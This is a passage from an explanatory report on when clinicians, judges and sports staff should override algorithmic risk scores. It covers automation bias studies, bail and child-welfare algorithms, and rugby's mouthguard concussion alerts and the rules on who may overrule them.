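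The judge received a report that scored each of these two risks from 1 to 6. The software recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new crime, about 16% of the total, and releasing the others. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants the software recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or face a new arrest, so a simple comparison of outcomes would confuse leniency with lack of skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or face a new arrest. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have produced 14 such cases, the judge's choices led to two more than the algorithm's would have.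 If the judge had followed the algorithm's ranking but released more people than it recommended, the two figures would be the same.

Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved if released.

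On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

The skilled minority of judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had similar years of experience and political affiliations, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic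 factors such as race.

The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A club would make a comparable mistake if it rested several healthy players because a teammate had just torn a hamstring.

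A club can learn only a limited amount from the study. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges, but most of their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled ones. The city had developed and tested its algorithm on local defendants, whereas few clubs have an injury model developed and tested on their own players. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. They had far less chance of discovering a decisive fact than a physiotherapist who can examine a player's leg. A physiotherapist's overrides could well be better than the judges', but that isn't safe to assume, because most of the judges presumably thought they were improving on the algorithm too.

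Public pressure did not make the judges in one study better at choosing when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little. A team doctor who expects criticism if a player is injured may likewise override fewer flags without getting better at choosing which ones to override.

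### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test of whether people notice when a risk score is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by a model from hundreds of items in public records. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home reached 18, staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

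For some time the software fed incorrect values into the model, often a zero where the family had a record. The displayed score was usually right or close, but sometimes far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made up to the end of 2017. They left out calls the law required staff to investigate.

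The staff had not ignored the tool. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the cases that would have needed a supervisor's approval to drop, and afterwards 71%. But their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among cases that should have needed a supervisor's approval to drop, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

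Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the software labelled mandatory and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode the mistaken labels only somewhat more often. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates.

The study doesn't show that staff realised the scores were faulty. They may have relied on what the caller told them and reached a sensible decision without giving the number much thought. A score also counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model should have displayed, whether or not it was accurate about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues did find some evidence that the decisions were good. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with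 15% of the others. But social workers could also be mistaken, and may have relied on some of the same records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff could still open the original records, which contained the correct values. They had also done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read those records. It is unclear whether people who joined after the tool arrived would do as well.

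A similar fault could easily occur at a club, as with the striker whose missing national-team data became a week of zeros. The physiotherapist has a fair chance of noticing the empty week if she can open the load history behind the 3% score. If she sees only a green tile, she would have to learn about the gap from the striker.

### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirmed or dismissed

Each alert from the sepsis tool TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss suspected sepsis. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multisite study of patient outcomes*, followed the tool's use in five American hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19%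 in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

This result suggests that failing to act on a correct alert can harm patients, but it is weak evidence about how well clinicians override. The comparison group combined alerts that clinicians had considered and dismissed with alerts that nobody had answered in time. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed quickly when the signs of sepsis were plain or the ward was well staffed. Either could have improved the patient's chances.

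The analysis included only patients who had sepsis, so it also left out every correct dismissal. Suppose clinicians dismiss alerts for 100 patients, ten of whom turn out to have sepsis. An analysis of only those ten would make dismissal look dangerous, although the clinicians were right about the other 90. To judge the clinicians' choices, a hospital would need to know what happened to all 100 patients.

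### Following a wrong prediction

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers usually test for it by giving clinicians cases with known answers and showing some of them a wrong prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) did this with 259 clinicians who treated patients with acute respiratory failure at hospitals in nine American states.

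Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any combination of which could be present. They did the first three cases unaided. For the other six, an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100, and three of these cases were ones in which the model had made a potentially harmful prediction. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the predictions. For the other half, the software withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results for the conditions with suspect predictions were:

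| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

A wrong prediction lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, although they had all the information needed to make the diagnosis. It led them to omit needed treatments and give unnecessary ones. The clinicians were answering an online survey, and might have been more careful with a real patient or less careful under pressure on a ward.

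Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make the bias more common, perhaps because there were too few cases to show a difference, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

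The smallest effect comes from a randomised trial of a model that diagnoses lung disease from tissue samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 readings (10%), pathologists adopted the model's error and became less accurate. In some of the other 108, the pathologist may have been wrong anyway.

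*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known earlier experiment with far more alarming results. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten all correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy, but its figures are a poor guide to ordinary practice because a 30% error rate straight after a perfect start is unusually effective at misleading people.

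Laboratory studies in general may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The child-welfare staff, who were making decisions about real families, also did better than most people in experiments.

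These experiments suggest that trained staff will follow some wrong scores but reject many others, and that beginners are more likely to follow wrong ones. They don't give a rate that a club could use, because in nearly all of them staff could find the correct answer in the X-ray, the tissue sample or the case notes. A physiotherapist can't check an injury score this way, because nobody knows yet whether the athlete will be injured.

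### Attempts to reduce automation bias

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, withholding doubtful predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the normal level, but clinicians still left out 42% of needed treatments, as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Some may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient did not have pneumonia, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, an advantage no real system would have.

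A coach could misread an ill player's grey tile in the same way, which is another reason for the tile to show that he is unavailable.

Explanations have helped people judge when to override a model less than many designers hoped. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 clinicians, some of whom saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with an image highlighting what the model had relied on, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The list of inputs recommended earlier carries less of this risk because it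 isn't meant to persuade anyone that the score is right.

General warnings also seem weak. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning doesn't help them decide which predictions to doubt. Showing the model's certainty for each case might work better, but the evidence is thin. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI system suggested the right answer and 40% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident when the system was on, whether or not its suggestion was right. Its developers now plan to display the model's certainty, which will help only if the stated certainty is accurate. Few developers of injury models have checked calibration,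 so a dashboard that displayed "90% certain" could easily lead to worse decisions.

Some evidence suggests that experience with AI tools helps people choose when to override them. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before lost 9 percentage points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions, compared with 12 points for the others. When the software withheld the wrong predictions, the experienced group returned to its normal accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 points. However, the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison. These results give a club a reason to let new staff practise on past cases, including some with wrong scores, but don't show that practice would work.

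Automation bias can persist even with the common-sense remedy of asking people for their own judgement before they see the score. Participants in the X-ray experiment had already given an answer, and some still switched to a wrong one. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave their own judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore replace some automation bias with stubbornness. It also gives a club the only clean record of what a physiotherapist would have decided without the score.

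Effort also affects whether people override a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that rejecting an AI tool's advice also burdens doctors more than accepting it. A doctor who accepts a tool's warning about a harmless-looking thyroid nodule orders a biopsy, while one who rejects it has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and accept the liability if the tool was right. A club that demands a page of justification for every override will probably get fewer overrides, including fewer good ones.

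Dashboards can also influence people by recommending an action alongside the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who follows one is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The line on the midfielder's tile that suggests less sprinting may therefore affect the coach more than the 12% beside it. Albright measured how often judges were lenient, not whether they were right, so a club can't tell from this result whether to remove the line.

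### Whether better models make overrides less useful

As models improve, people who disagree with them will more often be wrong. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared the company's system with a group of generalist physicians at diagnosing simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. On very hard published cases, the figures were 83% and 36%, even though the physicians could consult reference materials.

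The emergency figures imply that a physician should rarely overrule such a system on judgement alone. If the two make mistakes independently, the physician is right and the system wrong in about 9% of cases (0.47 × 0.20), while the reverse is true in about 42% (0.80 × 0.53). So when only one of them is right, it is the physician about 18% of the time. Even if the physicians had solved every case the system got wrong, that share would be only 27%. If the system were only as accurate as the physicians, it would be 50%.

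This is a strong argument against overrides that weigh the same facts differently, but a much weaker one against overrides based on facts the model lacks. In Microsoft's simulations, the physicians and the model could both get the relevant facts by asking for them, so the physicians had no private knowledge to contribute. Without the information that Meehl's professor has broken his leg, a more capable model would do no better than a simple one at predicting whether he will go to the cinema.

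Better models can still reduce the number of missing facts. A dashboard that included a fever question for players every morning, with a follow-up for vague answers, would record some of what the doctor now adds by hand. The doctor would have fewer valid grounds for an override, which would be an improvement. Some grounds would remain, because players hide symptoms, events happen after the last update, and a doctor may feel swelling that nobody has recorded.

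Better models also reduce the harm done by automation bias, even if people get no better at spotting errors. In the lung trial, the model was wrong in 2.3% of readings and pathologists adopted its error in a tenth of those, or about 0.2% of all readings. If the model had been wrong in 20% of readings and pathologists had trusted it as much, the figure would have been 2%. But part of the gain may be lost because people come to rely more on a system they have seen perform well, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues.

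Injury prediction is far from this position, and better reasoning can help only so much. A hamstring injury next week may depend on a slip that nobody could foresee, whereas a diagnosis is already true or false when the doctor makes it. Staff have more reason to question today's injury scores than a physician has to question Microsoft's system. But if a physiotherapist disagrees with a poor model and has no new facts, the base rate is usually a safer guide than either the model's score or the physiotherapist's judgment.

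## Who may override in sport, and in which direction

A physiotherapist may have an excellent reason to override a score but lack the authority to do so. Clubs have to decide who has that authority, and they can set different rules for upward and downward overrides. Letting someone raise a concern about a player with a green tile gives them much less power than letting them cancel an amber one.

### What each person knows and wants

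| Person | What they know best | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Team doctor | Diagnoses, test results, medication | The club pays them, and they may fear blame |
| Physiotherapist | How an injured part moves and feels from day to day | Closeness to the player, or pride in a recovery they managed |
| Sports scientist | Where the data came from and what goes into the score | They may have chosen the model and want staff to use it |
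| Coach | What the session or match will demand | Their job depends on results |
| Athlete | Symptoms, and what a match or a long career is worth to them | Selection, the next contract, loyalty to teammates |
| Club management | The cost of losing the player | Results, the player's market value, fear of legal claims |
| Independent doctor | The rules, and what the video of an incident shows | They hardly know the player, and gain nothing by keeping them on |

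Most of these interests favour playing, but over different periods. A club with a striker on a four-year contract loses a great deal if she tears a knee ligament. A coach who expects to lose the job by Christmas gains little if she is healthy in spring. The athlete has reasons both to play and to sit out, and is the only person in the table who would live with an injury.

### Rules that reserve medical decisions

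Sports medicine usually gives a doctor the final decision on whether an injured athlete can return to play. The Team Physician Consensus Statement, a joint document of American sports-medicine organisations updated in 2024, takes this position. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs most American college sport, goes further by requiring colleges to give their team physicians and athletic trainers (health professionals who treat injuries) "unchallengeable autonomous authority" over medical care and return to play. A coach can still leave out a player the doctor has cleared, but can't pick one the doctor has ruled out.

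Clinicians needed this protection. In *Pressure on Sports Medicine Clinicians to Prematurely Return Collegiate Athletes to Play After Concussion* (2015), Kroshus and colleagues surveyed about 900 physicians and athletic trainers at American colleges. Of these, 54% reported that coaches had pressed them to clear an athlete too early after a concussion, and 64% reported such pressure from athletes. Coaches pressed harder where the medical staff reported to the athletics department instead of a medical institution. The survey doesn't show how often clinicians gave in, and because it predates the college rule, it can't show whether the rule helped.

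Neither rule clearly covers an injury score, because both concern athletes who are ill or injured, and the midfielder with a 12% risk is not injured. Her coach could argue that easing her sprinting is a training decision, while the doctor could argue that any warning about injury is medical. Before the season, a club should decide whether each kind of flag is a medical or a training matter. Suspected concussion, illness and pain in a previously injured muscle are medical matters. A high workload ratio in a healthy player is weak evidence about a training plan, and the coach can reasonably decide how to respond after hearing from the sports scientist.

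### Rugby's mouthguard alert

Rugby union has gone further than most sports in setting rules for what happens when a measurement crosses a threshold. Elite players wear instrumented mouthguards, whose sensors measure how sharply the head accelerates and rotates. The linear threshold is 75 g (75 times the acceleration of gravity) for men and 65 g for women, and the rotational threshold for men and women is 4,500 radians per second squared. An impact above both the linear and rotational thresholds sends an alert to the match-day doctor, the independent doctor who oversees head injuries at elite matches. Like a risk score, the reading produces a flag that somebody might want to override, although it is a measurement rather than a probability.

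World Rugby, the sport's governing body, first announced lower figures of 70 g for men and 55 g for women, with a rotational threshold of 4,000, according to Sky Sports' *Head injuries in rugby*. From January 2024, an alert in elite competitions meant the player left the field for a head injury assessment. A doctor checks symptoms, memory and balance in the medical room while a temporary replacement plays. A player who passes can return after 12 minutes. Everyone assessed has a second assessment after the match and a third 36 to 48 hours after the injury, because concussion can take that long to appear.

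In the first weeks, Scotland's coach, Gregor Townsend, complained that alerts had taken two of his key players off during Six Nations matches, only for doctors to find them fit to return, as RugbyPass' *Smart mouthguard protocols updated by World Rugby after teething problems* reports. Weak signals in some stadiums also delayed alerts. In March 2024 World Rugby therefore let a doctor check the player on the field first. A doctor who had no concerns could let the player carry on and postpone the full assessment until half-time or full-time, but could not cancel it.

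World Rugby's October newsletter, *Players Matters* (2024), announced the return to immediate removal after the manufacturer boosted the signal. It also gave the first substantial figures. In 99 matches of the men's Six Nations and Super Rugby, the mouthguards produced 66 alerts, or one for every 1,421 head impacts recorded. World Rugby had aimed for about one alert per match and one per 1,000 impacts.

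A Bluetooth alert could take several seconds to reach the doctor. At the Women's World Cup in August 2025, World Rugby introduced mouthguards that also flash red. BBC's *Flashing mouthguards to indicate HIA at World Cup* (2025) explains that referees would stop play when they saw the light, whereas previously the doctor had waited for a break in play. The light also makes an alert hard to ignore, because opponents and television viewers can see it.

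South Africa's medical staff openly challenged the rule in November 2025, after their prop Gerhard Steenekamp triggered an alert in the 34th minute against Italy. They at first tried to keep him on, but the match-day doctor insisted that he go off, according to TNT Sports' *What are smart mouthguards in rugby union?* (2025). Ultimate Rugby's *A timeline of the Springboks match vs Italy* has him back on the field in the 41st minute, so he presumably passed his assessment. TNT Sports treats the episode as proof that rugby needs independent doctors. It does show that a team's medical staff may resist an alert even when the rule is clear. They may have judged Steenekamp's condition correctly, but they could not have known at the time that he would pass.

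Published accounts differ on whether the match-day doctor can waive a mouthguard alert. Six Nations Rugby's *Wider use of 'smart mouthguards' paints clearer picture for World Rugby* describes the doctor as deciding whether a player should leave after an alert. But that article repeats figures and a quotation from the October 2024 newsletter, in which World Rugby describes players leaving as soon as the doctor receives the alert. The current instructions, in World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguard (IMG) protocol for Match Day Doctors*, match the newsletter: the doctor receives the alert and tells the match officials to remove the player for assessment. Under that wording, the doctor cannot waive the alert, and medical judgement begins once the player is in the medical room.

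### How well the measurements pick out players

World Rugby made the alert binding although the evidence for its thresholds was limited. *Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events* (Allan, Tooby and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 2022/23 season of elite English club rugby, before alerts were in use. Players' mouthguards recorded 38,842 head impacts in men, 30 of which led to a player's removal for assessment. The researchers, who included World Rugby's chief medical officer, tested how well the readings separated those 30 impacts from a random sample of the rest.

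Mouthguard measurements separated the impacts that led to removals from other impacts very well, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95. A threshold of 24.3 g had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 88.7%. But removals are so rare that this threshold would be useless in a match. Applied to all 38,842 impacts, it would identify about 27 of the 30 removals and raise roughly 4,400 false alarms. Allan and colleagues estimate that thresholds of this kind would regularly produce more than 100 alerts in a men's match if every player wore a mouthguard.

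At 75 g, false alarms almost disappeared, but sensitivity was only 11.1% (3 of 27 men). For women, sensitivity at 65 g was 25%, based on only eight removals. World Rugby accepted the low sensitivity because frequent removals would have overwhelmed the doctors and turned players and coaches against the system.

The low sensitivity matters less than it appears to, because staff had already noticed something wrong with all of these players, and the alert is meant to find players whom staff miss. About 20% of concussions in elite men's rugby go unrecognised on the field. The study can't show how many of those an alert would catch, because it measured whether players were removed, not whether they had a concussion. Some players with high readings stayed on, and Allan and colleagues don't know whether any later developed symptoms.

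A larger set of women's cases gave similar results. Tierney, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Peak Power*, studied 28 removals of women and 30 of men, and found an AUC of 0.947 for linear acceleration in both groups. They favour peak power, the highest rate at which the head's kinetic energy changes during an impact. Its AUC was 0.961 for men but 0.923 for women, so it has no clear advantage over linear acceleration, which is simpler. They also note that World Rugby based its thresholds on how often such impacts occur, not on a direct link to concussion. Falvey (2025), in *Concussion Working Group Update 2025*, used the same approach for women's club rugby. After only 15 alerts in 72 matches, Falvey's slides gave 55 g as the threshold that would bring alerts closer to one impact in 1,000.

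A Stanford study described in Infobae's *Conmociones cerebrales* (2026) compared 47 impacts that led to a diagnosed concussion with 3,804 that did not, among 203 athletes in seven sports. Linear acceleration was the best single predictor of concussion, with an estimated risk of 50% at 100 g and more than 99% at 150 g. If risk follows the S-shaped logistic curve that researchers commonly use, it would be below about 9% at 75 g. A player who only just reaches the 75 g linear threshold is therefore much less likely to be concussed than not, though 47 cases from several sports are too few for a precise estimate.

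In the same study, adding rotational acceleration to linear acceleration did not improve the prediction. Rugby requires an impact to pass both thresholds, so a male player whose impact measured 95 g and 4,000 radians per second squared would not trigger an alert. If the Stanford result holds up in rugby, World Rugby would have a good reason to drop the rotational threshold for very large linear impacts.

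### Easy to remove, hard to return

The alert is part of a wider procedure with very different rules for upward and downward decisions. Under World Rugby's *HIA Procedures, Frequently Asked Questions*, a team's on-field medical staff, the referee or the match-day doctor can each call for an assessment. Once a team's medical staff have called for one and the referee has acknowledged it, their colleagues can't cancel it. Coaches can tell their medical staff about a worrying collision but can't call for an assessment or question one. Opposing staff have no say, so they can't have the other side's best player taken off for 12 minutes.

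The test's rules also make it easier to keep a player off than to return one. A player who passes every part must still stay off if the doctor has any clinical suspicion of concussion. A player who fails part of it can return only if something other than a head injury explains the result, as an old ankle sprain might explain a failed balance test. The team doctor must then consult the match-day doctor and record the explanation. According to Falvey's slides, the team doctor must get the original match-day doctor's agreement before overruling an abnormal result in the third assessment, which takes place days later. The software also warns any doctor whose judgement goes beyond the guidelines.

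The match-day doctor can remove a player against the team doctor's wishes, but only after several steps. Under World Rugby's *Match Day Doctor Responsibilities*, if the two doctors disagree about whether a video shows a clear sign of concussion, they review it together. If they still disagree, the player takes the assessment. If the result is normal and the dispute continues, they watch the video again. Only then can the match-day doctor impose permanent removal. World Rugby's *MDD rights and responsibilities* extends the power of removal to other injuries, again after discussion with the team doctor.

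A low mouthguard reading does not clear a player, and the match-day doctor must still remove anyone who shows signs of concussion. In RNZ's *Mouthguards that flash red with head impacts to be used* (2025), World Rugby's Lindsay Starling notes that a fairly small impact can cause concussion and warns against relying too much on the data. Clubs could apply the same principle to an injury dashboard by examining a player when the tile is amber and not skipping an examination just because it is green.

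World Rugby reports that 56% of players later found to have concussion used to return to play on the day of the injury, and that the figure has fallen below 8% since it introduced temporary replacements and the standard assessment. Growing awareness of concussion probably contributed, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of the new procedures. But most of the fall came before the mouthguards were introduced, which suggests that a quick, standard examination and a temporary replacement matter more than the sensor that prompts them.

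The second doctor's independence is less certain than the Steenekamp case suggests. World Rugby lets each competition decide whether the match-day doctor must be independent and what "independent" means. In rugby league, TotalRL's *Real-time trigger on mouthguards to be introduced in Super League 2026* (2026) reports that Super League adopted the same thresholds in February 2026 but sends the alert to the team's own medical staff. A flashing light makes it harder for them to do nothing, but the staff who respond first still work for a club that wants the player on the field.

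Community rugby rarely has two doctors at a match, and New Zealand relies on the referee instead. In grades that use the "blue card", described in New Zealand Rugby's *Concussion Management in Community Rugby*, the referee can remove any player with signs of suspected concussion. The player must then stand down for at least 21 days and get medical clearance. A referee with no medical training can therefore remove a player but can't clear them to return. A player removed by mistake misses at least three weeks, compared with 12 minutes in the elite game.

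### Why one rugby flag binds and another advises

In October 2026 World Rugby began using the same mouthguards to raise a second kind of flag, which does not require the player to rest. The outlier process, described in World Rugby's *Players Matters* (2026), counts a player's moderate head impacts in matches over three consecutive weeks. It flags men with more than 36 and women with more than 23. These thresholds are two standard deviations above what is typical in the elite game.

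| | Mouthguard alert | Outlier flag |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | One very large impact | Many moderate impacts over three weeks |
| How World Rugby set the threshold | By how often such impacts occur | By how far a count is from the typical one |
| What must or should follow | An immediate 12-minute assessment | A staff review, a check for symptoms and a conversation with the player |
| Who chooses the next step | The doctors, under fixed criteria | The team |
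| Effect on selection | The player is off until cleared | None |

World Rugby chose both thresholds by frequency, so better evidence doesn't explain the difference. It describes the outlier count as a measure of exposure, not harm, and Falvey acknowledged in earlier slides that nobody yet knew the count's clinical predictive value. The alert's link to concussion is stronger but still uncertain.

The burden of responding explains more. Suppose that missing a concussion is 50 times as bad as assessing a healthy player. By the odds rule used earlier for rest, an assessment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of concussion exceeds about 2%. An alert at 75 g could therefore justify an assessment even if nine in ten of the players flagged were fine. A compulsory week of rest for every outlier would be a far greater burden, and nobody can do the same calculation for it because the risk is unknown.

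The alert also leads to an examination that can largely determine whether the player has a concussion, whereas no examination can establish whether 40 moderate impacts in three weeks have harmed a player who has no symptoms. And while every player with a suspected concussion needs the same assessment, outliers may need different remedies. Rest would help a player who reached 40 by playing every minute, but if he reached it by tackling with his head in the wrong place, a week off would only postpone the next impact. World Rugby gives this as its reason for leaving the response to the team.

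An advisory flag is weak because the team also wants the player available. Staff could tell a tired flanker about his count on Monday and still pick him for a fourth match on Saturday. World Rugby calls the first 12 months an educational phase, so it may tighten the process later. It could require the team to review each outlier in writing and explain its response, without prescribing rest. The team would then have to consider the player's case, but the decision would stay with people who know how he plays.

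### The case for asymmetry in a club

A club can adapt rugby's approach as follows. The player or any member of the medical or performance staff can raise a concern, which holds until a clinician has examined the player. Only the team doctor, or a physiotherapist the doctor has named for muscle and joint problems, can cancel a medical flag. The coach can ask for an examination or choose to rest a player, but can't enter a medical override in either direction.

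The best argument for this asymmetry is that coaches and athletes push clinicians towards early return, as the survey by Kroshus and colleagues found. If anyone could cancel a flag, the most determined person would often prevail, and that person usually wants the player on the field. Requiring a named clinician to cancel a flag also lets a junior physiotherapist truthfully tell a coach that she has no power to do what he asks.

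Raising a concern about a player also takes less evidence than cancelling one. A single sign, such as a limp, is enough to raise a concern. Cancelling it usually means checking for several signs and finding none. Seeing her walk normally across the car park is not enough, because many injuries hurt only at a sprint.

This reasoning doesn't show that upward overrides are accurate. The bail judges who overrode their algorithm made mistakes both in detaining people and in releasing them. So a raised concern should lead to an examination before any day off. The rule should also be weaker for flags that predict poorly. Dismissing a workload ratio that predicts injury little better than chance should not require a doctor's signature.

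### What asymmetry costs

False alarms increase when more people can raise them. In the squad described earlier, the model leaves 768 injury-free player-weeks unflagged. Suppose five members of staff each independently raise a needless concern in 2% of those weeks. Together they would add about 74 false alarms to the model's 192. If each added alarm leads to a ten-minute examination, the examinations take about 12 hours of staff time in a season. If each instead keeps the player out of training for a day, the squad loses almost two player-days of training a week.

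In rugby, even short absences cause resentment. SA People's *World Rugby smart mouthguard* reports that three players left the field for assessments in one match between the Chiefs and the Crusaders, and all three returned. Scott Barrett, captain of the Crusaders, who lost by four points, called the measure "a step too far" and thought it could influence a result. A temporary replacement keeps the number of players equal but may be a much weaker player. A player's return doesn't prove the assessment was needless, because it was done to find out whether he could return.

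Mouthguard alerts also add to doctors' workload. An agenda in *Player Welfare updates* (Smith, 2025) lists the need for two match-day doctors because of mouthguard activity. With only one doctor, two alerts close together could leave that doctor supervising two assessments while watching the match.

A player can lose far more than 12 minutes by missing a selection. An established international who sits out a match because of a doubtful flag will probably play the next one, but a 19-year-old who misses her first start may lose her place if her replacement plays well. False alarms therefore do the most harm to players with the least standing in the squad, who are also the least likely to complain. A club can reduce this harm by examining flagged players before the selection meeting and by telling the coach whether a player is available but not showing the history of her tiles.

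Asymmetry can also encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors act to protect themselves from blame. If a doctor cancels a flag and the player tears a hamstring, everyone can see the decision and the injury, but nobody learns when a rested player would have been fine. A cautious doctor may then stop making downward overrides, so that every player above the threshold is kept out. A second clinician can share the decision, as the match-day doctor does when a team doctor overrules an abnormal test, and legal protection for clinicians who override would help where it exists. Because keeping the player out would otherwise always be the safest course for the doctor, the club should ask doctors to justify long absences as well as cancelled flags.

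The most serious drawback of an asymmetric rule is that players may stop reporting symptoms. Sky Sports quotes Éanna Falvey, World Rugby's chief medical officer, as saying that about 15% of concussions emerge only after the match, partly because some players decide to carry on. A player is more likely to mention a tight calf if she can still train that afternoon when the physiotherapist finds nothing. The rule therefore works only if players can be cleared quickly, and a club that can't examine them promptly should remove them from training for fewer kinds of concern.

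### The athlete's right to contest a score

A rugby player has almost no right to contest his removal during a match. If he refuses to cooperate with the assessment, the doctors treat him as concussed and he cannot play on. This is harsh but reasonable, because concussion can impair the judgement he would use to object, and the assessment takes only minutes.

The treatment of players who decline the mouthguard is harder to defend. The BBC reports that wearing one is not compulsory, and that some players object to the use of their data or to a Bluetooth unit in their mouth. But under World Rugby's procedures, a player without a mouthguard may not get the 12-minute assessment. If staff suspect concussion, they remove the player, who may be unable to return that day. World Rugby argues that the player lacks the protection of an alert and so needs more cautious management. That medical argument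 is sound, but the rule also means that a player whose only worry is privacy can lose playing time, so agreement to wear the device is not entirely voluntary.

Outside matches, a player has time to challenge her score properly. She should be able to see the score, its inputs and any override, and ask for a wrong input to be corrected. She should also be able to ask a clinician who doesn't answer to the coach to review a flag. She needs the same grounds as staff, such as a week of missing data, and wanting to play on Saturday isn't one of them.

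Players need to see the inputs, as the rugby outlier flag shows. If a player took the field without a valid mouthguard record, a model trained on more than 21,000 player-matches estimates the missing impact count. This is much better than recording zero, as the software did for the striker back from her national team. But suppose a player has 30 recorded impacts and the model adds eight for a match in which his mouthguard failed. His total of 38 makes him an outlier, and he can reasonably ask staff to check the video of that match before they change his training.

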